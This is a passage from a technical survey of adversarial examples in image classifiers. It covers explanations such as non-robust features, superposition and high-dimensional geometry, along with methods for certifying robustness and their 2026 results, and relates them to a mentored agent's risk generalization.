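The most consequential reply was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran trained one CIFAR-10 network to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. The attack searched for a change that made the first network give the target label while the other ten still gave the correct one. It succeeded 98.6% of the time within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Only 0.8% of these changes fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. A new network also learned nothing useful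 from training on images with these changes. In the fixed-target experiment, it gave the correct label for 2.5% of test images and the shifted label for 75.9%.

Adversarial examples can therefore exploit defects of a single network as well as patterns in the data. Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment with ordinary attacks was also less favorable to the feature account. The new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so visible content outweighed the faint patterns. With L2 changes, the correct label was slightly more common than the shifted one, at 33.2% against 27.3%, but the perturbation budget was five times the original.

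Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A neural network was robust early in training, but after it had trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its decision on almost every test image.

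Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that repairing a network's defects will not eliminate adversarial examples while useful non-robust features remain, not that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature.

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on altered inputs, so the definition alone cannot show whether the weakness is in the data or in the network. The mislabeled-image experiments are better evidence, because they test whether what an attack changes can be used to classify new photographs.

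### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. For each network they attacked, they trained four others from different random starting weights and measured how much the attack's change to an image altered the four networks' average output. They divided this by the typical difference in average output between unaltered images of the two classes. If the ratio is near zero, the change exploited a defect of the attacked network alone.

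On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was below 0.1 for 64.3% of successful attacks with a budget of 1/255. This share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. The smallest successful changes thus mostly exploit defects specific to that network, while larger ones mostly reverse patterns that other networks also use. The method assumes that what networks share comes from the data, so it could count a shared flaw as a feature.

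Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights that can vary slightly without harm, reduced the first figure from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the change needed to reverse a shared pattern stayed at about 0.013 per pixel. This suggests that the two weaknesses need different remedies.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They made CIFAR-10 images that carried only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which do not use labels. They then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the labels from what each network had learned. Under the least favorable method, networks trained on the robust images kept 79% of the accuracy obtained with the original images, while those trained on the non-robust images kept only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude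 that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But they took both sets of features from networks trained with labels, so other training methods may rely on fragile patterns of their own.

### Interference between stored features

A rival account puts the weakness in how a network stores features. Many researchers think that networks represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with n values has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can hold more features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature i is active to degree aᵢ and has a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

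aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The reading of a feature includes contributions from the features it overlaps with, and the sum of these contributions is called interference. Interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and an attacker can change every feature by 0.05. The direct effect on the reading of feature j is 0.05, and the effect through the other features is 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25.

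In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer values than there are classes. Because the correct label is known for every possible input, the researchers could confirm that an attack had not changed it.

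The changes that projected gradient descent found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. In networks with as many internal values as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

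The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two values, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes it was not aimed at (correlation 0.89). With ten values, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

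Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values. The more features a network stored, the more vulnerable it was, and adversarial training reduced the number stored. In an ImageNet classifier, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. No one can yet adjust superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

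They also reinterpret the mislabeled-image experiment. In their view, the noise-like changes activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, so a second network can learn from them even if no single faint pattern predicts the label. If interference is the cause, it might shrink if a network had more room to store its features, whereas any network trained for accuracy will tend to learn fragile patterns that are in the data itself.

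### A notion of similarity unlike ours

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose the measure by which the changes are small. In a problem they analyze, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, the classifier that best fits the data measures a change in any direction relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Similarly, in the two-coordinate example, moving x₂ from 0.01 to −0.01 is a tiny change in L-infinity, but relative to each coordinate's usual variation it is as large as moving x₁ from 1 to −1. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, L2 attacks do the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions, which is when the two measures agree.

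On this account, a network generalizes to similar inputs, where inputs are similar if they share the features it uses. Its decisions fail to generalize locally because closeness is measured in pixels, and inputs that are close in pixels can differ in those features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further question of whether these features are real aspects of the world that people cannot recognize.

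However, the network's notion of similarity differs from ours in more than sharpness. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Since the search began with noise and stopped once the network was confident, this figure does not describe typical images. But it shows that the network groups real cats with a vast number of images that resemble nothing. No data were available to check whether its features are meaningful for those images.

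### What this means for an agent

Relying on a non-robust feature does an agent no harm as long as the feature keeps predicting danger and nobody tampers with it. Suppose the lamps in the part of a warehouse where people work leave a faint pattern in the vehicle's camera images, and its network uses this pattern to recognize danger. As long as the lamps and the people stay in the same place, the network brakes where the mentor would.

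The pattern can even help local generalization of risk. In the X-ray example, L could be small because an extra coordinate separated dangerous cases from safe ones. A network's encoding can also allow a small L if it magnifies a pattern that predicts danger.

Defects of a single network are easier to guard against. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, then applied the small random crops, rotations and color changes used in the network's training. This restored the correct label about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples. An agent could catch many such defects by checking slightly altered copies of an image or consulting a second network. Neither check helps much against a misleading pattern that both networks learned from the same data.

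The dangerous case is a pattern that predicts safety in training but stops predicting it later. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found signs of this without an attacker. On a set of tissue images with nine classes, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 59% accuracy, averaged over the classes. A network that could use all features reached 88.6%, compared with 76.1% for an adversarially trained one. But after ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.8% against 24.9%. On corrupted retinal scans, it scored 60.9%, against 27.7% for the network that could use all features.

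The adversarially trained network did better on four of the five datasets. Adversarial training also removes other weaknesses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of non-robust features. Training on corrupted images might narrow the gap too.

If someone replaces the warehouse lamps, the network may encode a scene with a person in it close to scenes where the mentor drove on. A proposal to drive on would then look familiar, so only a routine question would expose the error. More data from before the replacement would not reveal the problem, because the pattern and the danger always coincided then.

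If the agent asked routine questions on 10% of steps, it would act in these scenes nine times on average before asking. The answer would add a record of braking but would not remove the misleading records of driving on, so the agent would remain at risk until the default policy learned to propose braking.

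## Explanation from high-dimensional geometry

Linearity and non-robust features are properties of networks and their training, so neither gives a reason to expect the same problem in a human mentor. Another explanation is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If it is right, then for any classifier that makes occasional mistakes, including a person, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

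### Why errors lie close to most points on a sphere

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a globe with radius 1, and we want to keep the errors as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement is a cap around the North Pole. The cap reaches down to a latitude of about 79 degrees, so the straight-line distance from a point on the equator to the nearest error is 1.27.

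In d dimensions, a point on the unit sphere has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. When d is large, each coordinate of a random point behaves like a Gaussian variable with that standard deviation. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the surface therefore starts at a height of only about 2.33/√d. With d = 500, this height is 0.104, or a latitude of 6 degrees, so the half of the sphere above the equator lies within about 0.104 of the cap.

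Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere adds that no other arrangement of the errors does better than a cap. If a classifier is wrong on a share p of a high-dimensional sphere, at least half of all points lie within about

−Φ⁻¹(p) / √d

of an error. This is the earlier formula for errors under noise, with 1/√d as the noise level. The table gives this distance for two error rates:

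| Dimension d | 1% errors | One error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance in high dimensions.

The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it also applies to a mentor. Suppose situations were spread evenly over a sphere with d = 150,528, and the mentor chose wrongly in 1% of them. At least half of all situations would then lie within 0.006 of a mistake. If copying the mistaken action adds 0.3 to the risk, local generalization of risk needs an L of at least 50, and this minimum grows like √d. However, a record from a random situation still has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, whatever the dimension.

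### Theorems about every classifier

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this bound and tested it on an artificial task. Each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere, where the correct label cannot change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

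An error rate this low would allow an average distance of at least 0.22, so this network was slightly less stable than the geometry allows. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was about as large as the theorem permits. So on this task, a network can become much more stable only by making far fewer errors.

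The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 makes it wrong. One of the three designs can represent a perfect rule and learned one from unlimited data. After training on a million examples, it had 325 of its 500 coefficients outside the range required for a perfect rule. Its estimated error rate was about 10^-20, yet it still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, based on the distances between training points, that solves the task almost perfectly from a modest number of examples.

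*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the result from spheres to any data with strong enough concentration of measure. The result again holds for every classifier that makes some errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They consider images in a cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Their assumption is that the class is not too concentrated. Let U be the highest probability density of the class, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

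1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a mistake in the exponent of the published theorem. If the class is uniform, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of its images. That is a very small change for a CIFAR-10-sized image, because two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart.

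If the classifier is perfect, the nearby image with a different label belongs to another class, so the theorem shows that the classes are close together, not that the classifier is unstable. For a perfect mentor, the theorem would mean that most situations are close to a boundary where the right action changes. Local generalization of risk could then hold with a moderate L only if the wrong action did little harm near these boundaries.

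The theorem also assumes that the classifier assigns a class label to every point in the cube. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the conclusion need not hold for a classifier that answers "don't know" over most of the cube. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. For an agent with a mentor, "don't know" means asking for help, so such an attack would lead the agent to ask a question rather than make a mistake.

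Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption about the data. They suppose that a generator produces each image from k independent Gaussian numbers, which might control things like lighting and shape. The generator must be smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of G. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images that a change of length η can push into another class is at least

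1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/G)² / 2).

With η = 2G this is 83%. If images are scaled so that their typical length is √k and G is 1, the change is 20% of an image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The theorem also shows that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a single small change that flips both classifications.

Fawzi and colleagues tested how much this limit explains by training a generator with k = 100 on CIFAR-10. They estimated that for a quarter of its images, no classifier can withstand every change of up to 10% of the image's length. Changes of 0.02% were enough to alter an ordinary network's classification of a quarter of the images, and changes of 0.2% were enough for an adversarially trained network. Real networks were 50 to 500 times less stable than the limit allows, so most of their instability must have another source.

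### Whether people are swayed too

All of these theorems would apply to human vision if their assumptions about the data held. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either very small changes can also fool people, or no smooth generator with a large k can produce the natural distribution of images. With k = 100, their theorem does not conflict with human robustness to very small changes, because its limit allows fairly large ones. They also note that the theorem limits the length of a change, not its visibility.

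The evidence on people is mostly indirect, since nobody can compute gradients for a person's visual system and use them to search for the worst change. Changes designed for networks generally don't alter people's answers, which is why researchers call them imperceptible. But some changes within the usual size limit do affect people. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues described earlier, labelers judged about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid after the attack, while an ordinary network fails on all the attacked images.

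This comparison favors people, because a change designed for a particular person might succeed more often than one designed for a network. Even so, people and ordinary networks are unlikely to share this weakness to the same degree.

### Real classes leave room for a stable classifier

The main objection to the geometric explanation is that real data are not distributed as the theorems assume. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the result for spheres as a warning about geometry and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

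Gilmer and colleagues found evidence for this objection themselves. On MNIST, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. They did this by cutting across the direction in which the digits vary most. No such direction exists for a sphere, which varies equally in every direction. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its errors could have been about five times as far away without being any rarer.

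The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees little when U is very large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how concentrated real classes are by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a box with about 10^-1,067 of the cube's volume. U must then be at least 10^1,067, and the theorem guarantees a nearby image with a different label only at distances of about 28, which is farther than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. At higher resolutions, the boxes filled an even smaller fraction of the cube. These figures are rough because the calculation required generating tens of thousands of altered copies per class, but the theorem would be uninformative even if they were far off.

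*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. This concentration does not guarantee robustness, because two classes concentrated in small volumes might still be next to each other.

Yang and colleagues supplied the missing evidence by measuring the distances between classes. In addition to the training-image gaps described earlier, they found that every CIFAR-10 test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. Except for a few duplicates and noisy images, training images from different classes in a subset of ImageNet were at least 0.180 apart, compared with the usual perturbation budget of 0.005.

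When different classes are at least 2r apart, the nearest-class classifier described earlier is both accurate and locally smooth. Give each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. The proof takes three steps:

1. At a genuine example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2.
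2. Moving the input by a distance D changes each score by at most D/r, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.
3. After a move shorter than r, the correct class still scores less than 1 and the others more than 1, so the label does not change.

This classifier requires the complete set of possible members of each class, but Yang and colleagues had only samples. Some unsampled images from different classes might be closer together than any sampled ones. Such pairs must be rare, though, since none appeared among the test images.

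The difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the same study had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 44% on test images. It had learned to classify reliably in the neighborhoods of its training images, but it often failed to do so around new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped somewhat, raising robust accuracy on house numbers from 54% to 62% with one training method. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it stresses the amount of training data.

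The gaps between classes mean that geometry does not rule out a stable network, and they support local generalization of risk in such data. But an agent needs to be stable in situations it has not seen, and that is where these networks lost most of their stability.

### Input dimension in trained networks

The theorems above and Yang and colleagues' proof that a stable classifier exists consider all possible classifiers, whereas experiments that vary the dimension test only trained networks. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height of the images exactly doubles the L2 change that the best possible classifier can withstand, so the change stays the same relative to the image's L2 norm. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool, while adversarially trained ones behaved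 roughly in line with the proof. They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than those trained on enlarged digits of nearly the same dimension, which suggests that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images instead. They used three sets of images (vegetable seeds, food and the output of ten image generators) at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs with and without three kinds of defense. As image size increased, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for generated images.

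This measure averages over pixels, which makes the trend look stronger than it does in L2. For the food images, the typical change per coordinate fell from about 0.018 to 0.008, but the number of coordinates grew 39-fold, so the L2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. A larger image therefore helps an attacker who needs the change to be faint in every pixel, but not one limited to a fixed L2 length.

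The study also does not establish why the networks became easier to fool per pixel as the images grew, even though real classes became more concentrated, which by itself weakens the theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the data or the design of the networks could be responsible. A shortage of data may also have contributed, because the number of original photographs stayed the same while the dimension grew.

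Making a network choose one particular wrong label took a larger change to the image than causing any error at all, but the difference was smaller for larger images. This matters for an agent that might mistake a dangerous situation for a safe one.

### How much of image space a network assigns to each class

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the relevant dimension is that of the set of all images a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, rather than that of the input or the data. If this set extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to almost any image, including photographs of other things.

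To measure a set's dimension, they collect images from it and find the variance λ along each principal direction. The dimension is then

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

Two directions with equal variance give a dimension of 2, but if one has a tenth of the other's variance, the dimension is 1.2. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this measure gave the figures reported earlier, about 3,060 for images found by searching from random noise and about 10 for natural images. A second method, based on distances between neighboring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

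To connect dimension with distance, they model the set as a k-dimensional ellipsoid with its center at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. Each of the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other k directions, only the part of the distance that extends beyond the ellipsoid counts.

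With d = 3,072 and k = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509, almost the same as the 512 expected between two random points. In Salvatore and colleagues' simulations, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has an L2 length of only 1.7. The model explains why distances should shrink as the ellipsoid's dimension rises, but not why adversarial changes are as small as they are.

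They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy. As expected, more robust networks had sets of lower dimension, and those sets were farther from random images. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero to about 600. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a dimension of about 250, far above that of natural images. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the search produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses for the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. For most other classes and networks, it produced images that looked like noise.

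The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes the instability. None of the networks was trained to reduce the dimension, so adversarial training may have lowered it as a side effect of making them stable. The 90% confidence threshold may also explain part of the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident even about photographs they label correctly, so the threshold selects a much more extreme set of images for them than for ordinary networks. A better test would reduce the dimension directly and check whether robust accuracy rises.

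High dimension also does not make instability unavoidable. Yang and colleagues' classifier labels every possible image, including pure noise, so its classes fill the whole cube. It is still stable around every genuine example, because its boundaries run through the gaps between genuine examples of different classes.

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, shows the same misplaced confidence. Salvatore and colleagues collected images that matched a caption about twice as well as ordinary photographs usually do. The resulting sets had more than 135,000 dimensions, out of 150,528 for the full image space. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", and the images for both looked like noise. An agent that treated a close match in CLIP's encoding as a sign of familiarity could find such an image more familiar than a real bedroom.

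## How large a stable neighborhood can be proved

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate proves that a network returns the same label everywhere within some distance of a given input, called the certified radius, so no attack within that distance can succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability and provability are separate properties. A network can be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always allows an exact proof, even if the radius is tiny.

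Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. They certify this radius by bounding the network's outputs, limiting its Lipschitz constant, or taking a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

### Bounding the output

The most direct method works out the range of values that each unit can take. Consider a small network that computes

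- u = x₁ − x₂ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise,
- v = x₂ − x₁ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise,
- score = 0.3 − u − v.

At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.3, so the label is positive. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, the coordinates differ by at most 0.2, so u and v each lie between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting both maximums gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the score, and the proof fails. But u and v can't both be positive, because v is 0 when x₁ is larger and u is 0 when x₂ is larger. The score is at least 0.1 in each case, so splitting the problem into these two cases proves that the label is stable.

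A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually find either a proof or a counterexample. However, each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 50 units can produce about 10^15. Brau and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The leading tools use tighter bounds than these simple ranges and split only where the bounds are too loose.

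Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 such tools performed in July 2026. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, narrowly ahead of Vibecheck, and proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, though some allowed only one pixel to change. On a harder set of 60 cases from six image classifiers, it settled 38. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, so exact methods are still far from handling the large transformers used in current AI systems.

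Proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, on a set of cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Brau and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which a different kind of certifier certified a digit classifier as stable out to a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of MNIST test images, but an attack found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share.

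### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

The second method designs the network so that the Lipschitz bound described earlier becomes useful. For scores with a constant of L in the L2 norm, that bound gives a certified radius of

(lead of the top label over the runner-up) / (√2 × L).

The formula needs only the scores the network already computes, so a certificate takes almost no extra time. AlexNet's constant was far too large for a useful certificate, so newer designs give every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at or below 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

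The top label also needs a large lead, so training penalizes the network unless the correct label leads by at least √2 × L × the desired radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, the correct label led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction erased that lead. In a network with L = 1, the correct label led by only 0.34, but this lead certified a radius of about 0.24.

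The constraint can reduce accuracy because it applies everywhere, including regions without data. Rosca and colleagues found that limiting a small network's constant to 1 in this way severely reduced its accuracy. Penalizing steep gradients only near the training data reduced accuracy much less, but it does not give a bound that holds everywhere.

Larger networks and more data have recovered some of the lost accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion weights by adjusting orthogonal matrices directly, so that they stayed orthogonal. On ImageNet, they reached 22.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. On CIFAR-10, adding artificial images to the training data raised one network's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 0.14.

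This approach doesn't suit standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

The third method works with any classifier, including one too large to analyze. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier's answer with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a true vote share of at least p, where p is more than one half, the result of the vote cannot change within an L2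 radius of

s × Φ⁻¹(p).

This resembles the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary because a flat boundary is the worst case. No other classifier that gives the label a share p at this input has a vote that flips after a shorter move. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the original network may still have an adversarial example much closer to the input.

Nobody can compute the true vote share of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

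1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Use the count to compute a value p that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8s.

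Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by making the vote close, even within the certified radius.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labeled 67% of photographs correctly with s = 0.25, but only 44% with s = 1. Newer versions clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Recent refinements of this approach have brought modest gains. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports ordinary accuracy two percentage points higher than an earlier method's on 250 ImageNet photographs, with a smaller gain at larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports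 that certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 rose from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### Smoothing and the L-infinity norm

The smoothing guarantee covers a ball in L2. Cohen and colleagues also proved that it cannot cover anything more if the vote shares are all that is known about the classifier. If every coordinate changes by r, the L2 length of the change is r√d. A certified L2 radius of R therefore guarantees stability in L-infinity only up to

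R / √d.

For a 224 by 224 color image, √d is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.003 in every coordinate, or about 0.8 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Covering the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per coordinate takes an L2 radius of about 6.1. Since the radius cannot exceed 3.8s with 100,000 copies, s would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

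This limit is less severe at higher resolution than the formula suggests. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier can then tolerate four times as much noise, so its L2 radius can grow fourfold. Because √d also grows fourfold, the L-infinity radius stays the same. This works when the extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbors, but not when the classifier needs detail that exists only at the finer scale.

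### The proved radii in 2026

The best results in these sources depend on the norm and the method. The bounding results come from networks that a team trained for the 2026 competition with methods that make proofs easier.

| Dataset and method | Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
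| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, bounding (Ladner and colleagues) | L-infinity, 0.008 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, bounding (Ladner and colleagues) | L-infinity, 0.031 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
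| ImageNet, smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | L2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | L2, 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The smoothing figures date from 2019, so they understate what smoothing can do now. Even then, smoothing certified more ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1 than the 2026 Lipschitz network did. The Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, though, and much faster to compute.

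Certified accuracy is far below the accuracy that networks achieve under attack. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, the best network labels about 75% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while a different network, trained for verification, has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Weak proofs explain very little of this gap, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of images for the certified network, so its true robust accuracy is at most about 36.8%. Most of the gap comes from the difference between the two networks. The network that performs best under attack has no certificate, and training a network so that a verifier can handle it greatly reduces its accuracy.

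At the smaller L-infinity radius of 0.008, proving stability is more of an obstacle. After 1,000 seconds on each image, the verifier left 6.6% of images undecided for the network in the table and 14.3% for a wider one.

The certified radii are also small compared with ordinary differences between images. Brightening a whole 224 by 224 image by one step out of 255 changes it by about 1.5 in L2, which is more than a radius of 1.16. The same brightening changes a CIFAR-10 image by 0.22, compared with the radius of 0.14 in the table.

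The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes are wide enough for much larger radii. A classifier could be stable out to an L-infinity distance of 0.106 around every CIFAR-10 training image, more than three times the largest L-infinity radius in the table. In their ImageNet subset, the corresponding distance is 0.09, about 30 times the L-infinity radius from the smoothing example.

### Certificates for policies

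A policy that chooses among a few actions is a classifier, so the same methods can certify its decision at a single step. One standard test in the competition uses 45 small networks that take five numbers as input and advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Three tools settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

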